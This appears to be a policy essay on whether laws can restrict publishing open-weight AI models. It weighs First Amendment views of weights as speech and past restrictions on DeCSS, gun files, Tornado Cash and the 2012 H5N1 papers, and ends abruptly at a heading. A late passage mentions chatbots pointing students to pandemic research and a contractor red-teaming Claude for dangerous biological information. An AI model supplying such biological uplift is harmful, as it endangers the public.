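Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Because people abroad can download any public file, an export rule that covered open weights would in practice require developers to get a licence to publish them. The government would then be taking the same position it took on Snuffle, and a developer could challenge the rule in court with Bernstein's argument.

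### The dispute over weights as speech

Whether that argument would succeed depends partly on whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein thinks they generally are not. Programmers read source code and learn from it, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and even an expert cannot tell what they mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. Their main use is to make a computer do something. On this view weights resemble object code, which Fletcher left out of her ruling.

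Rozenshtein borrows an example from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr, who criticized the *Junger* decision. A padlock is not speech, even if handing one over may be the best way to teach someone how it works. If an object counted as speech whenever it conveyed information about itself, the First Amendment would cover everything. Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as someone who distributes weights to protest AI regulation. The government could still restrict that person if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and went no further than necessary.

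He applied a similar argument to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Lawfare, 2024), written with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. They argue that humans don't write weights and can't read them, so weights almost never express anyone's ideas. A safety law, they say, would restrict weights because of what a model can do. They compare such a law to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

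Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, disagrees. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he separates a model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. The weights encode a huge collection of human writing, and people choose what goes into it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC. Paradis compares these choices to those of an editor, and notes that the Supreme Court has protected people who compile other people's speech.

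Paradis also has a good answer to the complaint that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a CD-ROM either, and a government could not ban a disc of political essays for that reason. But a disc player returns the same essays every time, whereas a language model produces new text on almost any subject, including text its developer never considered and might reject. Paradis concedes that models abstract their material much further than a disc does, but sees no reason in existing law why this should matter.

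Both sides have a point, because they are describing different kinds of law. If a government banned models whose output criticized it, Paradis's comparison with an editor would fit well, and Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down such a law. A rule against releasing a model that can design a pathogen has little to do with the developer's editorial opinions. The comparison with object code seems to fit such a rule better, though the Supreme Court has not settled the matter. Mark and Scher (2025) take a middle position in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they would still class a restriction on open release as a prior restraint.

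### How much harm each view requires

Suppose Congress bans the release of a new open model that would help criminals steal billions of dollars a year from pensioners but would kill nobody. The harm falls far below any mass-casualty threshold, and whether the ban survives in court would depend on how judges classify the model's weights.

| How a court treats weights | What the government must show | Likely result for the fraud ban |
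|---|---|---|
| Not speech | An ordinary legitimate reason | It stands |
| Partly expressive, partly functional | A real harm, an important interest and a restriction no broader than necessary | It probably stands if the evidence is good |
| Pure speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule | Uncertain, since prosecuting the thieves might be enough |
| Speech that the government wants to stop under the Pentagon Papers test | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people | It fails |

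The bar for an important interest is quite low. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein point out that the Supreme Court has accepted preventing petty crime, and even preserving access to broadcast television, as substantial interests. They think preventing mass-casualty harm would easily qualify. Judges have used a test of this kind to uphold an order against DVD-copying code, where the harm was copyright infringement.

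Strict scrutiny is harder to satisfy, but it does not require mass death either. Paradis expects laws on libel, trade secrets and intellectual property to keep applying to models, and he notes that some national-security restrictions have survived the test. Only the standard in the last row of the table comes close to a severity threshold, and even a pandemic might not meet it. After a developer released a dangerous model, somebody would still have to decide to use it, make the agent and spread it, so a judge who followed Brennan could accept that millions might die and still find that the damage was neither inevitable nor immediate.

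Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argued that a series of Supreme Court rulings had left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In October 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposed that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections, so that regulation could proceed without first settling whether weights are speech.

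Fletcher's opinion illustrates what courts have expected from licensing systems for speech: a decision within a short, fixed time, prompt review by a judge, and criteria specific enough to limit officials' discretion. In some cases the government must also go to court and prove that it may block the publication. These safeguards set no minimum level of harm, so an official could refuse a licence over a danger smaller than a pandemic, but would have to give a reason that a judge could check.

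When Vagle was writing, the federal government already had a de facto system for licensing AI models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had described two weeks earlier. Bernstein could read the regulations he was fighting, but according to Conner, the Trump administration had not released the text of this system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

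## DVD-copying code, gun files and Tornado Cash: restrictions for smaller harms

American courts and officials have restricted published code over film piracy, home-made guns and money laundering. These cases count against the claim that only the threat of mass death has led to restrictions.

### The film studios and DeCSS

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997 and scrambled the discs with a system called CSS. A player needed keys to unscramble a disc, and the studios licensed those keys only to manufacturers who agreed to keep them secret. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed player. He then wrote DeCSS, a program that unscrambles a disc and saves the film as an ordinary computer file. The copy looked almost identical to the original, and free software could shrink it enough to send over the internet.

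Johansen apparently wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an open-source operating system that had no licensed player at the time. The studios were worried about copying, as was Congress, which had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 for fear that pirates were overwhelming ordinary copyright enforcement. The Act forbids people to make or distribute a tool that is designed primarily to get around a digital lock, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A studio doesn't have to show that anyone used the tool to pirate a film.

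Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put an article about DeCSS on his website in November 1999. He included the program and links to other sites that carried it. He later testified that leaving out the code would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture". Eight studios sued him, alleging entirely financial harm. In August 2000 a trial judge ordered him not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it, though he could still write about the program.

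The Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). The judges accepted that code can be speech when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. They included object code, on which the Ninth Circuit had given no opinion in Bernstein's encryption case. But they found that the Act applied to DeCSS because of what the program made a computer do, which they did not count as speech.

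Because the judges found that the ban targeted the code's function, they applied intermediate scrutiny, the test the Sixth Circuit had chosen for Junger's encryption code. Preventing piracy was a substantial enough interest, and the ban could stand even if milder measures existed, as long as it did not burden much more speech than necessary. If Congress had banned DeCSS because of the ideas it expressed, the ban would have faced strict scrutiny, and Corley could have defeated it by pointing to a milder measure that worked as well, perhaps suing the people who copied films.

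The ban on links is harder to defend on these grounds. Hilden (2001), in *The Dubious Logic of Prohibiting Journalists from Posting*, criticized the court for stopping a journalist from even linking to the code. A link contains no decryption code, and readers use links to check a reporter's claims. But one click on a link could fetch the whole program, so a ban on posting alone would have been easy to evade.

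The order against Corley stayed in place, though it probably prevented little copying. Hundreds of websites had started posting DeCSS by the end of 1999, and some refused the studios' demands to remove it. In the hydrogen bomb case, by contrast, the government gave up after a single newspaper printed similar material.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes gun rights, publishes computer files for making firearms. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer can make. The pistol has no serial number, so the police cannot trace it. The company has also published files for AR-15 rifle parts.

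In May 2013, days after the Liberator files appeared, the State Department told the company to take them down while officials decided whether they fell under arms-export rules, which had once applied to encryption. The company complied, and sued two years later. In 2016 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the rules during the lawsuit, partly because nobody could recall files posted in the meantime if the government eventually won. Warren had relied on the same difference between reversible and irreversible mistakes in 1979, when the irreversible harm he feared was nuclear war.

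The State Department agreed in a July 2018 settlement to let the company publish its gun files. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement on 31 July. In 2020 the Trump administration moved regulation of most such files to the Commerce Department, which kept export controls on ready-to-print gun files posted online.

New Jersey had meanwhile acted on its own. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, arguing that people could use the files to make untraceable guns and assault weapons that were illegal in the state. The company stopped posting the files and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. In November the legislature banned this too, making it a crime to distribute such files by any means to anyone in New Jersey without a gun manufacturer's licence. The law's definition of "distribute" includes displaying,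 sharing and advertising. A designer may still write the files, but using a 3D printer to make a gun without a licence is a separate crime. Delaware and California later passed their own laws against sharing gun files.

Supporters of these laws worry mainly about who gets the guns. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) describes a person printing a gun at home with no background check or age verification. Most deaths from such guns would come one or a few at a time. A rifle could kill more people at once. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed about 60 people, many of them with AR-15-style rifles. If 50 deaths count as mass-casualty harm, the rifle files might just qualify. But New Jersey's law also applies to the files for a single-shot pistol, so its legislators were not using such a threshold.

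In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the company's challenge in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that code is sometimes speech, but that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". She rejected the comparison between code and a musical score made in Junger's encryption case, because performing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. Under her approach, a court considers the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what ideas it conveys, if any.

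The company lost because its complaint did not answer these questions. It listed many types of file, including plain-text notes about gun law, but did not make clear which ones New Jersey had banned or what the banned ones expressed. The trial judge had given the company a chance to add details, and it declined. New Jersey therefore never had to prove that the files would lead to any shooting.

Everytown Law overstates the ruling by presenting it as confirmation that the Constitution allows states to regulate these files, since the judges never decided whether gun files are speech. The Second Amendment Foundation, the company's co-plaintiff, understates it in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) by blaming the dismissal largely on "legal technicalities". Under the ruling's new rule, programmers must show that their code is expressive before the First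 Amendment protects it at all. If they fail, the state needs only an ordinary legitimate reason for the restriction, and the severity of the harm hardly matters.

Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to reject that rule. The company argues that its files make nothing by themselves, because a user must supply software, a printer, materials and judgement. The argument is stronger for gun files than it would have been for DeCSS, which needed only a disc and a few clicks. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey first declined to respond, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court asked for a response. The justices had not yet said whether they would hear the case.

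New Jersey's law is still in force. Defense Distributed began sharing its files online again in 2020, but it screens visitors and excludes people abroad and New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence. According to its petition, users have downloaded the files millions of times.

### Sanctions on a payment mixer

Cryptocurrencies such as ether record every payment on a public ledger, so anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can follow that person's money. Tornado Cash is open-source software that hides the link between the address money comes from and the address it goes to. A user pays a fixed sum into a shared pool and receives a secret code. The user can later use the code to prove mathematically that one of the deposits was theirs, without revealing which, and withdraw the same sum to a new address. The software runs as smart contracts, programs stored on the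 cryptocurrency's network. Its developers gave up the power to change the main contracts, so nobody can alter or delete them.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022. It accused the mixer of laundering more than $7 billion, including money stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers. The sanctions barred Americans from sending money through the listed contracts, but the Treasury explained in September that people could still copy, post and teach the source code. The code-hosting site GitHub had removed the project before then and restored the code only after that explanation. For several weeks, GitHub's caution had extended a restriction on using the software to publishing it as well.

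When the Treasury reissued its sanctions on Tornado Cash in November 2022, it connected the stolen money to North Korea's weapons of mass destruction. But for the mixer to contribute to mass deaths this way, hackers would have to launder the money through it, North Korea would have to spend the money on weapons it could not otherwise afford, and someone would have to use them. The Treasury had already sanctioned the mixer three months earlier over money laundering and cybercrime, so it evidently did not think it needed the weapons argument.

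In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash's smart contracts. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' property, and the judges held that contracts nobody can change are not property. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The outcome depended on the legal meaning of "property", and the laundering was no less harmful than before.

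The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of the mixer's founders, continued. Prosecutors accused him of helping to launder more than $1 billion. *After Tornado Cash Trial Roman Storm 59 page Motion for Acquittal* (Lee, 2026) reports that the alleged total included money for the Lazarus Group. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a group that lobbies for this kind of software.

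The charges concerned running a service, not writing or posting code. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* explains that the sanctions charge, for example, rests on the claim that Storm kept operating the mixer after August 2022. The DeFi Education Fund still told the court that the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer whose code is later misused". That seems too strong, because most programmers who publish code do not run a business with it. But publishing code and running a business with it are unusually hard to distinguish when the software keeps running whatever its developers do.

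Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. His lawyers cite a recent Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. The judge heard arguments in April 2026. She had not yet ruled in August, when she postponed his retrial on the other two charges to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). In February 2026, some members of Congress introduced a bipartisan bill to protect developers from prosecution.

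### Single-purpose and general-purpose tools

A defender of the threshold can reasonably reply that society lost little by restricting DeCSS, the gun files and Tornado Cash because each had one main use. An operating system or a language model has far more lawful uses, and only a much graver harm could justify giving those up.

Some made-up numbers show why this is appealing. Suppose a piracy tool causes $50 million of harm a year and its lawful uses are worth $10 million. A restriction that stopped all use of the tool would leave society $40 million a year better off. If a general-purpose program causes the same harm but its lawful uses are worth $10 billion, the harm would have to grow two hundredfold before a ban broke even.

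Lawmakers often reason in a similar way. Under the copyright Act, it matters what a tool's designers primarily made it for, and New Jersey's law covers only files that can program a printer to make a gun or its parts. In 2025 the British government proposed a ban on AI tools made to generate child sexual abuse images, but the ban would not cover ordinary image generators. Plastic filament for 3D printers is a highly general-purpose product, and when San Diego County sued a filament maker in 2026, it objected to the company's marketing ties to printed guns (Edwards, 2026, *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*).

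The gun files fit the defence best, because a Liberator file is useful mainly for making a Liberator. But many Americans may lawfully make their own guns, and the company says that people also use its files to study and modify designs. How much people lose under a ban depends partly on how much one values home gunmaking, and the two sides disagree about that.

DeCSS fits less well. It only unscrambled discs, but people could want that for several reasons, including using a Linux computer to watch a film they had bought. The Act treats unscrambling a disc as breaking a lock even if nobody pirates anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt people whose lawful uses would otherwise suffer, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that a court upheld one such exemption, for repairing medical devices. But these exemptions protect the person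 who breaks the lock, not the person who distributes the tool, so someone can be allowed to break a lock and still have no lawful way to get the software to do it.

The Act also affected research. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had broken the protection on digital music, was threatened with legal action if he presented his findings. A law against single-purpose tools can therefore discourage people from publishing general knowledge about security.

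Tornado Cash fits worst. It too had one function, but many law-abiding people want financial privacy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the network the mixer runs on, said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine. The Treasury's $7 billion was roughly all the money that had passed through the mixer by 2022, while prosecutors accused Storm of helping to launder more than $1 billion. These figures suggest that perhaps a seventh of the money was criminal. The true share may be higher because some laundering goes undetected, but it is still hard to call crime the mixer's one main use.

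Encryption is also a problem for the defence as a description of history, because the government restricted encryption for years despite its major lawful uses. The defence better explains why officials later loosened the rules as encryption's commercial value grew.

The defence also gives up the fixed threshold. If the harm needed to justify a restriction rises and falls with the value of a tool's lawful uses, the defender is weighing harms against benefits like everyone else.

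The whole value of a technology also should not count against every restriction on it, because people may have substitutes. Rozenshtein points out that most people who use AI models reach them through a company's servers and don't need the weights. He accepts that a ban that kept people from using models at all might violate their own speech rights, much as a ban on selling a video game would. A rule against releasing one model's weights would therefore harm most users far less than a ban on AI. The loss would fall mainly on researchers and businesses that need to modify a model or run it privately, and its size would depend on how good the remaining open models were.

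## The bird flu papers, 2011–2012

Film piracy and money laundering were enough to bring restrictions on code, but two scientific papers that might have helped someone start a pandemic were published in full in 2012. Each described how a team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people because their airways are similar to ours. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both teams' work.

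H5N1 was devastating bird populations, but it rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them. About 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. A version that spread as widely as past pandemic flu would kill many millions, even if it killed only 1% of those infected.

### The first recommendation

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over publication. In December the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the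 experiments. NIH passed this advice on as a non-binding recommendation, although the 1985 directive on fundamental research would have let the government classify the work.

Board members explained their reasons in January 2012, in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that a person, group or government could use the papers to cause a pandemic deadlier than the 1918 flu, and they judged the risk to be "of unusually high magnitude". They gave no probability. They weighed the size of the catastrophe against the benefits of publication rather than treating it as decisive.

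In 2005 the board had reviewed two papers on the 1918 flu virus, which killed around 50 million people. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) recounts that an opinion article in the *New York Times* compared the virus's published genome to the design for a weapon of mass destruction. The board supported publication, and the editor of *Science* argued that the work could help prevent another pandemic. In 2011 the board gave the opposite advice, although pandemic-scale harm was at stake in both reviews.

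### The reversal in March 2012

At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. The US government then asked the board to consider revised versions of the papers, new data and a classified security briefing. At its meeting on 29–30 March, the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12–6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, once he had made some scientific clarifications.

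NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supports open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety, or unless the risks are so great that "no amount of potential benefits" could justify them. The second exception is close to a severity threshold. The majority did not think either exception applied to the papers. They believed the altered viruses were probably not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone cause a disaster soon. They also said Fouchier's paper should not add any information that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

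The six dissenters thought that his viruses appeared to be as harmful as the original strain and that his paper would immediately help an attacker. They also doubted that the paper would do much good in the near future, because health officials had no system that could spot a dangerous new flu strain before it spread. Both groups took the possibility of a pandemic seriously but disagreed about how much this paper would contribute to one.

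Fouchier had also changed how he described the virus. In 2011 he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by the following spring he was emphasizing that it spread less readily than seasonal flu. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, the public health researchers Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) quote the board member Michael Imperiale as complaining that the original paper had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal to the ferrets.

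Withholding the details made sense only if health officials who needed them could still get them. Ken Berns, another board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international system for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on". The majority also worried that censorship would damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was circulating. Those countries share virus samples with foreign laboratories and expect a share of the benefits, so withholding the papers might have made a pandemic harder to stop. Since either publishing or withholding could have contributed to pandemic deaths, the board could not decide on the scale of the potential harm alone.

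Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the meeting had been "one-sided". According to CTV News, he said the board heard how useful the data would be for monitoring bird flu but was not briefed on how well the monitoring worked. NIH replied that it had aimed for the most rigorous scientific review possible.

The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, *The Scientist* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

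### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. European Union rules control exports of "dual-use" technology, and the controlled items include highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses. The Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal would be an export. Enemark writes that no European government had ever required a scientist to get a permit before submitting a paper to an international journal. According to slides on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the American debate had taken the Dutch government by surprise, and an export licence seemed to be the only instrument available to it.

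The rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier doubted that they applied to him. He first planned to publish without a licence, but he risked up to six years in prison and eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (2012).

Erasmus challenged the principle in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to require a licence, and CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar future studies would also need one. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015. According to The Trench, a disarmament website, the appeals judges thought the lower court should never have heard the case because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. As with Bernstein's encryption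 code, the dispute ended without a lasting ruling on whether a government may require an export licence for a publication.

### Two estimates of the risk from accidents

After publication, the debate moved from the papers to the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board had worried mainly about deliberate misuse and less about accidents, at least at first. In December 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* how many people a laboratory accident could be expected to kill.

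They began with US records of laboratory work on dangerous microbes. At biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, four staff infections were recorded over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied that rate by the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic and by the number of people the pandemic would kill.

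| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a staff infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of 7 billion people who catch it | 24% | 38% |
| Share of those people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

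They published a result of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, which differs slightly from the bottom row because of rounding and similar small discrepancies. They also gave 2 million as the lowest number of deaths in a pandemic. That looks like a slip, since their own inputs give about 17 million, and 2 million deaths at a 0.01% chance would give only 200 expected deaths, not 2,000. The range is wide mostly because the death rate varies sixtyfold.

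A second set of records, from a US government institute's laboratories, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, the estimate was between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Flu laboratories often have better protection than the average level 3 laboratory, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which made the infection rate look too low, and some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States.

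A month later Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), recalculated the risk for his own laboratory, where ten people had access. His staff worked through airtight gloves fitted to sealed cabinets and were vaccinated against the virus. He concluded that an accidental infection would spread to another person less than once in 33 billion years. Seven adjustments make the yearly chance about 40 million times lower than in Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a laboratory of that size.

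| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduction in risk | His basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, and counting by worker | 14 times | No recorded infection in the US data involved a virus |
| Better containment and training | 10 times | An assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 times | About 65% effectiveness in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 times | About 80% effectiveness |
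| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 times | An assumption informed by earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 times | Contacts fall from about 100 people to one or none |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 times | Ferret experiments |

The three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for most of the gap. Without them, his estimate would be only about 400 times lower than theirs. In their reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary and argued that vaccines and drugs would probably make an infected worker only five to eight times less infectious. They also objected to the first adjustment, arguing that even if nobody has seen a viral infection in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true yearly rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%. That is close to the 0.2% they started with.

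Fouchier also multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if each worked independently of the others. But quarantine and drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in a hundred went unnoticed and spread as easily as any other, the chance of onward spread would be between 0.05% and 0.6%, about 200 times Fouchier's figures, even if the safeguards worked perfectly in the other 99 cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which dangerous material left a secure laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know what it contained.

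Fouchier seems right that the original estimate understated how safe a well-run laboratory is, but his figure of 33 billion years is far more precise than his evidence allows. He also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably be less dangerous to humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that this would weaken the case for doing the research. If only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but three out of four warnings based on those viruses would be false alarms.

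Fouchier had a better point about natural pandemics, which had occurred about every 30 years, a yearly chance of roughly 3%. Lipsitch and Inglesby's first set of records implies that one laboratory would add at most about a twenty-fifth of that risk. Their second set implies a yearly chance of up to 0.6% for each full-time worker, nearly a fifth of the natural risk. But the natural risk exists whether or not anyone does the experiments, so the comparison supports Fouchier only if the research makes natural pandemics less likely or less deadly.

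Agreement on the size of the catastrophe would not have settled this argument, because the estimates of its probability were too far apart. For a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people, the upper end of Fouchier's probabilities gives about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year, while the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's per-laboratory range gives nearly 2 million.

The government later commissioned an analysis from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States. That is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, which was for a single laboratory, but far above Fouchier's. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents. Neither Fouchier nor Lipsitch and Inglesby had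 estimated how much the two published papers would help an attacker, the question the board had faced in 2012.

### Restrictions on experiments and funding

The restrictions that followed applied mostly to experiments and their funding. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, but it lasted about a year. In March the US government introduced reviews for federally funded work on 15 dangerous agents, including H5N1. Epstein criticizes this policy for holding research that could cause a pandemic to the same standard as research with much less severe risks.

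Stricter rules for H5N1 research followed in 2013. Before paying for an experiment, funders had to check, among other things, that the virus could arise in nature and that no safer method could answer the same question. They also had to expect the researchers to share their results broadly. The rules let funders turn down a dangerous experiment, but made openness a condition of funding.

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby reported that 18 NIH projects might fall under it. Epstein attributes the pause to safety failures at government laboratories that year, including shipments of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. None of those incidents involved an engineered pandemic virus. The worst possible outcome of the experiments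 was no worse than in 2012, but officials had new evidence that accidents happened even in the best-known laboratories.

The Department of Health and Human Services ended its part of the pause in December 2017 with a new review policy. A project needed extra review if researchers expected to create a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. This was close to a pandemic-scale threshold, but crossing it led to a comparison of risks and benefits, not an automatic ban. By 2025 the department had reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of the third and rejected the fourth. The criterion for results had also changed from sharing them "broadly" to communicating them "responsibly", which left more room to withhold details.

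Then covid killed millions of people, although Epstein described the virus as only modestly virulent. The biosecurity board recommended a lower threshold, and a policy issued in May 2024 extended the reviews to pathogens likely to cause moderate disease. Like the earlier policies, it covered only federally funded research.

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. The order also cut off federal money for dangerous experiments of this kind in countries such as China and Iran, and directed agencies to suspend them in the United States until the new policy was ready. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, leaving the suspension with no fixed end.

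### Managed access to biological data

The 2012 board had wanted a way to share sensitive findings only with people who needed them. Enemark later proposed a version for export law, in which a government unsure about full publication could license a scientist to send findings to selected recipients. He noted that sharing findings this way would probably help the scientist's career less than a paper in *Science*.

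In 2025 and 2026 biosecurity researchers developed a similar idea for the data used to train AI models in biology. Under managed access, data holders vet people who request the data before releasing it, with stricter checks for riskier data. In a 2025 statement, more than 100 scientists called for safeguards on AI in biology. Yassif, who had signed it, argued in a 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, that some information about human pathogens could help people train models to design dangerous new pathogens. NTI also published a framework that year for tiered access to the most powerful biological models themselves.

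Yassif's proposal concentrates on the very large datasets that scientists will generate over the next few years. This avoids a difficulty the board faced with Fouchier's paper, when the experiments were over and the main result was public before anyone had agreed on how to share the details. Yassif does not want to remove existing data from the internet, which would probably fail and could harm public health work.

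It also offers a compromise to people who think only a pandemic could justify restrictions, since most biological data would stay open. But somebody would still have to run the system, which no agency wanted to do in 2012, and decide which scientists to trust. A laboratory in a poor country with frequent bird flu outbreaks might badly need the data but have little standing with the people who controlled it. Yassif also leaves open whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough. If they had to cover broader sets of biological data, many more scientists would need permission for ordinary research.

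## The 2023 argument from biology against open language models

In a 2023 class exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked chatbots how to start a pandemic, and the chatbots recommended the bird flu papers. By then many people worried less about any single paper than about software that could find such papers, explain them and answer a beginner's questions.

Open language models were a new issue in 2023. Early that year, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody leaked them online about a week later. In July, the company published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. The same month, Dario Amodei told Congress that AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably", and that there was a substantial risk they would fill in the rest within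 two to three years.

Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had analysed the risks of flu experiments, to spend more than 150 hours testing what dangerous biological information its chatbot Claude would give out. Anthropic published its conclusions but not the data. In November, two days after the White House issued an executive order on AI, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that people repeatedly cited this danger as a reason for caution about open-sourcing AI systems.

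Matsakis compares the debate to one from 1995. After a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to ban bomb recipes from the internet, and Congress later made sharing them illegal in narrow circumstances. Homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people. The pandemic feared in 2023 would have killed thousands of times as many, but nobody had yet used a chatbot to cause one.

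### Two exercises at MIT

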